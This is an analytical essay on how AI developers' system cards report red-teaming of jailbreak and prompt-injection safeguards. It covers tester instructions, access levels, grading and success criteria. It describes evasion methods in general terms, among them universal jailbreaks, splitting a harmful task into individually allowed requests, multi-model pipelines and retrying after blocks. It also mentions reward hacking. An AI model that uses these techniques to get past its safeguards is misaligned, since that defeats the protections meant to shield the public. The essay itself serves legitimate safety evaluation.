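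Both cards give prompt injection its own chapter or section, but neither company breaks the results down by these five harms. Results also vary widely by surface. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in coding and 29.7% succeeded in a web browser, both without extra safeguards. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the attacks and scenarios differed, but any claim that a model is "robust to prompt injection" should specify the surface. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports a perfect score against known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 91.0% against stronger attacks through search and function calls.

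### How instructions steer what testers find

Two teams testing the same harm and attack surface can get different results because their instructions differ. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in two stages, starting with a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated). They found thirteen ways in which the instructions varied. Some told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk area and broke it down into categories.

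The second stage was an experiment with AI attackers. The researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the least detailed versions named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed named step-by-step instructions for making ricin.

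An attacking model produced 100 prompts from each version and refined them with an established automated method. The team ran all of them against five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model judged whether each response gave actionable help.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail: low / medium / high | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
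| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Examples: with / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Naming a narrower target lowered the success rate of attacks for physical and autonomy harms, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harms. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions were broad and 5.3% when they named a specific danger such as ricin, probably because naming a well-known danger triggered refusals that vaguer requests did not.

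The result for the level of detail is the most reliable because the researchers controlled that level directly. They didn't separately vary the examples and definitions, which came with the five original templates, so something else about those templates could explain part of the difference. They also used no human testers, who might react to instructions differently from an AI model. When they repeated the experiment with a proprietary frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target, they found the same main patterns.

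The effects are real but modest. In the team's statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a change of target model. The instruction features in the table accounted for only about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Wording can easily change the ranking of two systems with similar results, but it won't make a secure system insecure.

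Feffer and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that an attack success rate is uninterpretable without the instructions given to testers. A reader can still learn something from a very high rate or from a comparison that uses the same instructions throughout. But they are right that a test can't rule out harms it didn't cover, and that developers should disclose more. Where the exact instructions would help attackers, they suggest describing the main features, such as length and whether examples were included. The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cards describe some of the tasks they gave testers but don't print the full instructions.

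### Testing the model, the product or the whole system

A developer also has to choose whether to test the model alone, the product with its system prompt, classifiers and tools, or the whole system, including identity checks, monitoring and account bans.

There is a strong argument for basing the scope on the product and its specification, a written account of what the product should and shouldn't do for its users. People use products rather than bare models, and the same model can behave very differently in two products. In the self-harm conversations, Fable 5 behaved appropriately 58% of the time through the API without a system prompt, but 96% of the time in Anthropic's own chat product. In the browser tests, the safeguards then in use cut the share of successful prompt injections from 29.7% to 6.5%, and an updated set reduced it to zero. Testing only the bare model would have missed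 both improvements.

A specification also gives testers a clearer standard than a general request to find something harmful. Under Anthropic's August policy for biology, for example, Fable 5 should explain a patient's lab results but shouldn't help with professional virology. Testers can check whether it fails by refusing the first request or by answering the second.

The main weakness of this approach is that a specification contains only the harms its writers thought of. A tester who follows it closely will test the developer's expectations but may miss problems nobody expected. That is a good reason to let some testers work at their own discretion, as Anthropic did when it asked UK AISI to test Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

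Tests of the bare model are still necessary because other companies build on it. A business that uses Fable 5 through the API doesn't automatically get the system prompt that improved the self-harm results. Anthropic encourages these customers to add similar protections, but it can't be sure they will. For them, the 58% may be more accurate than the 96%.

Monitoring and account bans are the hardest safeguards to test before release. OpenAI, for instance, can escalate an account for review after repeated suspicious requests. To test this properly, someone would have to act like a real attacker for days or weeks and see whether the company noticed.

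### The case for concentrating on catastrophic harms

Expert red-teamers are scarce, and both companies spent most of these experts' time on the harms that could hurt the most people, mainly because those harms are so severe. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology at launch because a single case of misuse could be catastrophic, while blocking too much would frustrate legitimate users. A company can usually notice and correct a mistake about a moderate harm, but it might not get the chance to correct one about a biological weapon.

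OpenAI focuses more on universal jailbreaks than on jailbreaks that unblock a single answer. It reasons that someone who wants to build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack needs help with many steps, so the safeguards have many chances to stop them. For a cyberattack, it expects the attacker to need dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if every turn needs its own jailbreak.

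Whether imperfect safeguards can stop a long attack depends on what happens after a turn is blocked. Suppose each turn has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards and the attacker needs 50 turns. If one block ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is about 0.5%. If the attacker can retry blocked turns, finishing takes about 56 tries on average. The protection therefore depends on measures that make retrying difficult, such as account bans. It also depends on attackers needing the model for most of the steps, which may not be true of an expert who is stuck on just one.

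The argument also doesn't apply to every harm. A person in crisis can be hurt by one conversation, without any jailbreak or chain of steps. Harms like this are much more common than attempts to build weapons, and even a small failure rate can affect many people when a product has a very large user base.

Human red-teaming may not be the best way to measure these everyday harms. OpenAI also replayed a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, with Sol writing the final reply, to estimate how often it would break the rules in normal use. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol, and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. A team of attackers could not produce such estimates. The replay method is limited because it depends on what people asked an earlier model and leaves out conversations with images.

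It is reasonable for developers to save their best attackers for catastrophic harms, provided that they also test other harms seriously and don't treat success in one area as proof of general safety. OpenAI tested its models in simulated conversations about self-harm, which it made deliberately difficult. Despite its work on GPT-5.6's cyber and biology safeguards, only 85.6% of Sol's replies complied with the policy, compared with 97.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model two versions older.

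## Who tested the model and with what access

A system card often lists internal teams, outside firms and a government institute together, though they may have worked under very different conditions. Some testers send messages to a fixed environment and learn only that they were blocked, while others see how the safeguards classified each message. If neither group breaks the system, the second group's failure is much stronger evidence that the safeguards work.

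### The main kinds of testers

A developer's own staff usually have the most access. They know the policies, can attack every version, and have tools that the company doesn't sell. Anthropic, for instance, built its automated attacker for Fable 5 on a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training. But staff may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguards. OpenAI gives this as one reason for using outside testers, who it says help protect it against "self-confirmation".

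Contracted firms do red-teaming as a business. Anthropic names three that attacked its cyber safeguards before Fable 5's launch (Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE) and mentions another partner without naming it. OpenAI doesn't name any of the four private organizations that tested GPT-5.6, so readers can't look up their record. It prefers firms it has worked with over many launches because they already know its policies. That probably makes them more efficient, but it could also make them think about violations the way OpenAI does, and it gives them a reason to want the next contract.

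Bounty participants are outsiders who compete for rewards. Gray Swan ran two competitions for Anthropic's cyber safeguards, one public and one private. A public competition brings in many people with different habits and ideas, but the developer can't safely show them much. The private competition let participants attack Fable 5 itself, but Anthropic verified them first, which limited how many could take part. Anthropic also hires crowd workers through data-work platforms for adversarial testing, though the Fable 5 card doesn't attribute any particular result to them.

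Government institutes, such as UK AISI and its US counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), don't depend on developers for income and can set their own agenda. Anthropic gave UK AISI the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards to test however it liked. But the institutes still depend on developers for access. UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5, but Anthropic kept the next model, Mythos 5.1, out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The reason is unclear from the article. Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected US organizations, but UK AISI still tested it. If a card has no government result, the institute may not have had access to the model.

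Specialist organizations such as SecureBio mostly measure dangerous capabilities, but some also test safeguards. SecureBio ran its BioTIER benchmark, a mix of requests that a model should and shouldn't refuse, on GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. These results are useful evidence of which requests the safeguards block, but BioTIER doesn't test how well the safeguards withstand jailbreak attempts.

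### Pay and permission to publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. These terms come from a post that treats such assessments as separate from red-teaming, so OpenAI's contracts with jailbreak testers may differ.

Bounties pay participants only for succeeding. This gives them a strong reason to find flaws, but someone who spends a week establishing that an approach doesn't work earns nothing. Participants may stop trying once they realize the odds are poor, so a lack of successful attacks may partly reflect a lack of interest. Anthropic's private competition was so difficult that the company continued it as hourly paid work to keep people engaged.

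OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the contract excerpts it has released, unreleased models and their outputs, the assessor's own work, and the contract terms are all confidential, and assessors need written approval before publishing. One excerpt makes an exception for noncommercial research on publicly released versions, and most of its confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets.

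OpenAI's review of outside reports doesn't block all bad news. The company has approved reports by several organizations, and SecureBio published its finding about the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after the model's release. Still, readers see only what OpenAI approved and can't tell what a tester wanted to add, so a passage in the tester's own words is better evidence than the developer's summary. The Fable 5 card quotes UK AISI's findings at length, while OpenAI describes the institute's work on GPT-5.6 in its own words.

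### From the ordinary product to full internals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way to describe what outside testers get, with separate categories for access to the model, information about it, and time. The taxonomy was written for tests of what a model can do, but most of it also works for tests of safeguards. The table lists the taxonomy's levels of model access, and the last column applies them to jailbreak testing.

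| Model access | What testers can do | What it adds to a jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the released product like any customer | Shows what the public can do, but only after launch |
| Black-box | Query the model before release and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning; this can include versions without refusal training or classifiers | Gives the developer a chance to fix problems before launch |
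| Grey-box | Also see how the classifiers respond and how likely the model considers each possible next word, observe some internal activity, and retrain the model on their own data | Shows which safeguard stopped an attempt |
| White-box | Inspect and change the model's internal activity, and test the classifiers separately from the model | May reveal weaknesses that testers would miss by only sending requests |

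A tester can have a given kind of access without having everything listed in its row. OpenAI describes UK AISI's access to GPT-5.6 as "extensive grey box access", but everything it lists concerns the safeguards. It doesn't mention retraining the model or viewing its internal activity. Information about the safeguards is probably the most useful part of grey box access for finding jailbreaks.

The taxonomy defines three access levels. Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, Level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. They considered Level 2 clearly within reach for the leading companies because they thought it unlikely to pose significant security risks. OpenAI and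 Anthropic had already given UK AISI and CAISI some of what Level 2 involves, such as classifier scores and known vulnerabilities.

Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to try to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They say companies that sign the Code are asked to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but that the Code doesn't define this concretely. The Code refers to best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods, which they match to Levels 1, 2 and 3. This matching is their own interpretation, and they expect the levels to change as practice does.

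They suggest that Level 1 might be enough for a minor update, Level 2 for a large jump in capability, and Level 3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results. By that standard, Fable 5 was a candidate for Level 3, the deepest access, because Anthropic treated testing of the cyber safeguards as essential to its release decision.

Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Someone who knows how a classifier responds and which attacks have worked before could do real damage by leaking that information. Preparing and supervising access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and activity logs. Testers can also get grey-box access through an online interface, so the model never leaves the developer's servers. These measures are reasonable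 for a small number of trusted organizations but wouldn't work well for a public bounty.

### Time, query limits, documents and staff help

Charnock and colleagues report that the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have often given testers much less time, including about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, testers mostly run methods they already have, and usually can't design new ones or repeat a test that went wrong.

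For GPT-5.6, the four private organizations had about 25 business days before the broad release. That meets the 20-day standard, but only about 17 of those days came before the limited preview. SecureBio had about 15 business days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

Query limits matter most for automated testing, which may need thousands of requests to find a rare failure or to estimate how often an attack works. Testers who are limited to a chat window or quickly reach a usage cap can't send that many. Charnock and colleagues note that the limits on ordinary products can prevent testers from getting statistically meaningful results.

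Documents save testers time. Testers who have the exact policy know which requests the system should block, so they don't waste days on something the developer allows. They can also look for places where the classifiers don't match the policy. The taxonomy ranges from a list of safeguards, through their design and measured performance, to direct access to the classifiers and the data used for safety training. Even Level 1, which has "minimal information" in its name, includes the design and performance of the filters.

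Testers also need someone at the company who can answer questions and fix technical problems. A configuration problem, for example, kept UK AISI from checking OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies appoint a liaison for each evaluation.

These forms of access affect one another, but one can't fully replace another. A team with only a week can make little use of extensive documentation. Deeper model access can partly make up for a short testing period because testers learn more from each query.

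### The Fable 5 bounty and the GPT-5.6 tests

The table compares the access that the two cards describe.

| | Fable 5 public bounty | Private organizations on GPT-5.6 | UK AISI on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Custom endpoint that behaves like the product | Successive versions of the system |
| API access | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Live classifier labels | None reported | Yes | Yes |
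| Reasoning of the safety monitor | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Exact policy wording | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Time | Still running at launch | More than a month | Several rounds |

Participants in the Fable 5 bounty worked in a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on Gray Swan's platform. They could write the system prompt, send several prompts in one attempt, and use extra tools, including other AI models, as long as the tested model did the key intellectual work. But they had no API access and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both restrictions among the reasons for limited confidence in the results.

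In both respects, the participants had less access than API customers had to Fable 5 from launch day. Anthropic let its in-house automated attacker go back after a block, as it expected real attackers to do. That attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. The public bounty produced only two task-specific jailbreaks despite many attempts.

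These figures suggest that access made a difference, though they aren't directly comparable. The 5% is the share of tasks an automated system completed on Fable 5, while the bounty's successes came from people attacking Opus 4.8. Anthropic considers some of the tasks simple and dual-use, and doesn't think the remaining 5% indicates a significant weakness. Even so, the in-house result is better evidence than the bounty of how Fable 5 holds up against a well-equipped attacker.

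The bounty was still worth running, mainly for the variety of attempts. A participant who doesn't know the safeguards may try something an expert would dismiss. The bounty also shows that casual attempts rarely work, which is useful because most people who try to misuse a product aren't experts.

While testing GPT-5.6, the four private organizations could see how the classifiers labeled each message and read the reasoning of the safety monitor, the AI model that decides whether to block a response. OpenAI calls this level of access "unprecedented" and points out that real attackers wouldn't have the live feedback. API access also let the organizations use automated methods alongside human experts.

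UK AISI had both kinds of feedback as well as the exact wording of the policies. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, and they often took only hours to develop. Some worked on long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Some jailbreaks get past a model's safeguards but make its answers too muddled to be much help, but these appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skills.

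Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between the two models, but the institute broke them both times.

OpenAI deserves credit for printing such an unflattering result in its own card, but a reader could easily miss it. It is on page 77 of 80, and the list of key points at the front describes the testing as more intensive than for any earlier release without mentioning what UK AISI found.

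The private organizations had almost the same access, so if they found no universal jailbreaks, skill, methods or effort probably explain the difference in results. OpenAI reports only that it mitigated all their findings, not how many there were or how serious they were.

UK AISI's results also can't show which company has the stronger safeguards. The institute had not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before the model launched, but it had only a short time to test and was still adapting its methods. It warned that the work wasn't directly comparable to its tests of other safeguards.

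### Whether extra access exaggerates the risk

Live feedback can make a jailbreak much easier to find. A tester who sees that one classifier almost missed a request knows what to work on next, while an outsider might need many attempts to learn the same thing. OpenAI can also restrict or ban an account that repeatedly sets off its monitors, which slows down real attackers but presumably not invited testers. So the hours UK AISI needed aren't an estimate of how long a real attacker would take.

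But attackers have advantages of their own after release. They have months instead of weeks, there are far more of them, and they can share what they learn. Most people may take far too long to find a jailbreak, but only one person has to find it and post it online. No developer can reproduce those conditions before launch, and giving a few experts extra information is a practical way to partly compensate.

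Ordinary customers also get more feedback than the term "black-box" suggests. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic's apps notify the user that another model has answered. In the API, the response includes a reason for the refusal and its category. This feedback is much cruder than live labels, but a patient attacker can still learn something from each failure. Anthropic has good reason to provide it, because legitimate users need to know why a request failed.

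Extra access therefore distorts how long it takes to find a jailbreak more than whether one exists. The classifier labels helped UK AISI find weaknesses that were already in GPT-5.6. Its results are strong evidence that every version it attacked had universal jailbreaks that a skilled team could find, but weak evidence about how soon someone without those advantages would find them. To measure that, a developer could have two similar teams attack the same safeguards, one with the feedback and one without. Neither the Fable 5 card nor the GPT-5.6 card reports such a comparison.

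For the same reason, a failed attack is more informative when the testers had more access. If experts with live labels and plenty of time find nothing, an outsider will probably struggle too. Participants in the Fable 5 bounty had fewer tools than a paying customer, so their failure doesn't show that customers would fail too.

### Access to the newest models

For GPT-6 Astra, four private organizations again had grey-box access, through a testing API that showed them blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards. OpenAI asked them to submit their attack attempts so that it could reproduce any findings. The organizations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. This is more reassuring than the same result from testers who couldn't see how the safeguards responded. But the description is less detailed than the one for GPT-5.6, and doesn't specify how long the organizations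 had or whether they could still read the safety monitor's reasoning.

OpenAI's own testers, who could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks in Astra, so the outside organizations' failure to find any doesn't mean there were none. OpenAI's testers may have succeeded because of that extra access, or because they had more computing power and better automated attackers.

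The Astra card's section on jailbreak testing doesn't mention UK AISI, which had broken the safeguards of the two previous generations. Elsewhere, the card lists the institute as an outside evaluator of the model's alignment and monitorability (how well people can detect misbehavior by reading its reasoning). UK AISI may have tested the safeguards without OpenAI reporting it. But the card includes nothing equivalent to the most informative outside test in the GPT-5.6 card, so Astra's better outside results may be partly due to a change in who tested it.

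Later work by the institute doesn't fill this gap. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) tested whether the models could break into a realistic company network without human help. The institute disabled OpenAI's cyber safeguards first, so the results show what the models can do, not how well those safeguards work.

In its short public summary of Astra's safety, OpenAI cites "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as part of the evidence that Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't name the testers or describe their access. This wording would still be accurate if the outside testers had used only the ordinary product.

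## What counts as a successful attack

Two teams can attack the same system with the same access and still report different success rates, because they count different things as a success. The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cards use four main criteria:

- The model produces text that its developer's policy prohibits.
- The answer would give someone meaningful help in doing harm.
- The model completes a whole harmful task, such as encrypting a victim's files.
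- One method works across many harmful tasks (a universal jailbreak).

OpenAI uses the first criterion in its tests with difficult prompts and the second in its multi-turn jailbreak test. Anthropic uses the third for its automated attacker. Both companies ask outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks.

A lenient criterion reveals weaknesses early, since a model that answers one prohibited question may soon answer others. A strict one is closer to the harm people worry about, but it lets a developer report no successful attacks even when testers obtained a lot of prohibited material from the model.

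The first criterion depends on the developer's policy, which can change. Before Fable 5.1's release, Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 24 scenarios, each with a code file containing a known vulnerability. According to Anthropic, the attacker got the model to identify the vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to produce a working exploit. Anthropic doesn't count this as a failure because it now lets Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5 blocked more of this work, so the same outputs might have counted as a minor jailbreak in June.

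### How testers grade an attempt

The most objective method is an automatic check. In Anthropic's internal test, an AI attacker tries to get the model to do something concrete in an isolated computing environment, and a program checks whether the model did it. ExploitBench also uses software to verify each of 16 exploitation abilities separately. It repeats the checks with the computer's memory laid out differently, so a model can't pass by hard-coding an answer.

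These checks have weaknesses too. A program can confirm that something encrypted the files, but not necessarily that the tested model did it. This matters in Anthropic's June test because the attacker was a version of Opus 4.7, and Anthropic had chosen tasks that Opus 4.7 could usually complete. Anthropic also uses a grader that looks for reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the task.

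Many harmful answers are text that can't be checked by running it as code, so testers often grade them against a rubric, a written list of what makes an answer acceptable or not. Anthropic uses a separate rubric for each risk area in its multi-turn tests, and it warns against comparing scores across areas because some rubrics are harder than others. Fable 5's scores of 88% for child safety and 58% for self-harm therefore don't show that it handles child safety better.

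Grading criteria also need to specify which parts of the output count. In some of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 correctly left sensitive material out of its final answer but included it in the summary of its reasoning, which users may also see. In another test, a user asked for the warning signs of grooming. The model identified the risk of misuse but only added warnings and still gave specific examples of what abusers say. A grader that checked mainly for a cautious tone would probably have passed that answer.

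Human experts are better at judging whether an answer would help an attacker, but they can disagree about which answers count as successful attacks. Trajectory Labs reported 11 "candidate breaks" of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that the model had followed its policy in all of them. In one, it had found and patched a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic allows individually. Six of those ten produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model that supplied the critical steps.

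Anthropic has a reasonable case for not counting these. Fable 5.1 was never given the overall goal, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated it. But a real attacker can also use two models, and Anthropic's own definition of a jailbreak includes "multi-agent pipelines". Whether these should count depends on how much Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without it, but the card doesn't report a test of this.

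### Where judge models go wrong

Red-teaming can produce thousands of answers, so testers often use another AI model to grade them. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied how the choice of grader affects the results. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading model.

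The team then ran two attacks on two fairly old open-weight models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and had eight automated graders judge the same answers. One grader checked only for refusal phrases, three were safety classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions. One researcher also labeled the 1,040 answers from one attack by hand. For that attack, two of the classifiers ranked the two models in opposite order.

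| Grader | Success rate on Llama 2 | Success rate on Llama 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench gap could be due to chance, but the OpenAI Moderation gap remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human did not count as successes, and 32 of those were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or weapons. It scores the answer without the request as input, so it probably flagged the refusals because of their subject. The HarmBench classifier mostly missed misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews.

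The reported success rate also depends on the score an answer needs to count as a success. One GPT-4o grader rated answers from 1 to 5. The attack succeeded 4.6% of the time when a score of 3 or higher counted, and 1.3% of the time when only a 5 did.

Some of the disagreements come from different definitions of success rather than mistakes. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether a model did what the user asked and whether the result could cause harm. One model, asked for fake news, wrote a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. It had mostly followed the request, but the story wouldn't fool anyone. A tester could reasonably count this as a successful attack or not, as long as the report explains which definition it uses.

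All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the 112 they disagreed about included 39 of the 48 that the human had labeled as successes, so they were least consistent on the answers that mattered most. The study is limited because it used small models and one person's labels, which the researchers don't treat as the truth. I still expect similar problems with newer graders, because part of the disagreement is about what harm means.

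A judge's mistakes can also make two equally safe systems look different, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. For a single attempt at each goal, the expected result is:

measured rate = (true rate × share of real successes the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures the judge wrongly counts)

In one example, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, the judge more often misses real successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it more often counts failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%.

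False alarms matter even more when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 1% of attacks work, and the judge catches 95% of those but also counts 5% of the failures as successes. The measured rate is then about 5.9%, and most of the reported successes are mistakes. Checking apparent successes by hand therefore becomes more important as safeguards improve.

Grader errors matter more when the attacker gets more tries. OpenAI reports a worst-case score in its multi-turn jailbreak test of GPT-5.6, and notes that with a large attack budget both the model and the grader have to withstand every attempt. A grader that wrongly counts 1% of safe answers as successful attacks has a 63% chance of recording at least one success in 100 attempts on a perfectly safe model. OpenAI expects the scores to vary more at high budgets and describes the results as "directional rather than definitive".

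### One attempt or hundreds

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers often report attack success rate as the share of goals an attacker achieved rather than the share of attempts that worked, and that the attacker may have had one try at each goal or several hundred.

In one published comparison, a new method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each goal and needed only one to work, while the older method was graded on a single answer. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the new method is better.

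The team also took 160 requests from another study, with no jailbreak added, and sent each one 50 times to Llama 2 with a setting that made its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in that study had a success rate of 88%, though with a different judge. Repeated attempts may therefore explain much of the success attributed to clever attacks.

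Some of the requests in that study weren't clearly harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the ten about political activities and found that complying with only one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such requests isn't good evidence that a model is unsafe.

Two rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. Rates in different system cards can fail the first condition just because they use different units. On self-harm, OpenAI reports that 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's individual replies followed OpenAI's policy, while Anthropic reports that Fable 5 behaved appropriately throughout 58% of conversations. If every reply independently had an 85.6% chance of being acceptable, only about 21% of ten-reply conversations would be acceptable throughout. Real replies aren't independent, and the companies used different conversations,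 so the two percentages don't show which model is better.

### Two definitions of "universal"

Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Anthropic's tasks range from a few tool uses to long interactions. A jailbreak that worked every time but only for ransomware would be dangerous, though not universal.

OpenAI starts with a lower threshold. Its private testers must show that an attack produces prohibited output on "multiple examples", but the card doesn't specify how many. OpenAI grades the examples with separate rubrics for cybersecurity and biology. If an attack passes, OpenAI tries it on longer tests, such as CyberGym and ExploitBench.

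The longer tests show whether the attack works on many tasks and whether the model remains capable while jailbroken. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, for example, barely reduced Sol's ability.

OpenAI's approach is better for finding problems early, because testers can report an attack before they have made it work on long tasks. Anthropic's definition is closer to the outcome the company fears most, but the June card has no term for the wide range of attacks between a jailbreak for one task and a universal one, such as an attack that works on a third of the tasks.

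The difference also affects comparisons between the companies, because "no universal jailbreak" is an easier claim to make under Anthropic's definition than under OpenAI's first filter. But this doesn't fully explain why UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and not in Fable 5. With some of the jailbreaks it found, GPT-5.6 completed long agentic tasks and seemed to keep its abilities, so those jailbreaks went well beyond the first filter.

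### UK AISI's interim result on Fable 5

UK AISI's early work on Fable 5 can count as a success or a failure depending on the criterion. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, in which the model uses tools over many turns. The model sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but the testers couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks. They were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

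The table applies each criterion to these findings. The judgments are based on the institute's short published statement, which doesn't include transcripts or success rates.

| Criterion | Did UK AISI's jailbreak meet it? |
|---|---|
| Prohibited text | Yes, within a few hours |
| Meaningful help with harm | Probably, but the statement doesn't grade how useful the answers were |
| Completion of a whole task | Not reliably for long tasks |
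| OpenAI's first filter for a universal jailbreak | Probably, since one approach worked on several questions |
| OpenAI's longer agentic tests | Not shown |
| Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak | No |

So Anthropic could accurately write that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, even though UK AISI had gotten past the safeguards on the first day. OpenAI would probably have treated the same finding about one of its own models as a candidate universal jailbreak and moved on to longer tests.

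The word "reliable" in the institute's statement also makes it unclear whether the model finished a long task occasionally or never. This matters because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers mainly on long agentic tasks because it thinks widespread abuse depends on them. This may partly explain why single questions got past the classifiers more easily. The priority is sensible, but an experienced attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

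The partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks had no success, but UK AISI succeeded within hours on the same kind of request, probably because it developed its own attacks.

UK AISI warned that the time and effort it spent don't measure Fable 5's relative robustness. For example, UK AISI broke both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within hours, but this doesn't show that they are equally robust. In that time, it got Fable 5 to answer single questions, whereas it often found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. Even this difference doesn't allow a fair comparison, because the testing conditions differed, including the testers' access.

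### Task completion and classifier recall

Anthropic and OpenAI measured different things in their cyber tests. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks, compared with 73% for Opus 4.7 and 57% for Opus 4.8 with their default safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cyber examples in its test for GPT-5.6. The 19.4% it missed is not an attack success rate, so it can't be compared with the 5% for Fable 5.

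The 80.6% is the system's recall, the share of harmful examples it flagged. The examples were fixed, so no attacker was adapting to the system. The system caught 74.9% when it checked the prompts and 79.8% when it checked the model's output. The combined figure is higher, presumably because each check catches some cases the other misses. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that blocked everything would score 100%.

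Anthropic's 5% figure is the share of whole tasks that an adaptive attacker completed. The attacker could run the model for up to 400 turns on each task and go back after a block. The attacker had to get past both the model's own refusals and the classifiers.

An attacker's completion rate can't be calculated from a monitor's recall alone. Suppose a monitor misses 19.4% of harmful messages at random, and a task needs ten of them to get through. If one block ends the attempt, the completion rate is near zero. If the attacker can retry each blocked message, the task takes about 52 messages on average, so with a limit of 400 the completion rate is near 100%. In practice, misses aren't random, and a monitor that catches a request once will often catch it again.

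The cards contain several other percentages that look similar.

| Figure | What it counts | What the attacker faced |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Fable 5) | Short tasks that an adaptive attacker completed | The model and its classifiers |
| 80.6% (GPT-5.6) | Harmful examples that the monitoring system caught | No live attacker |
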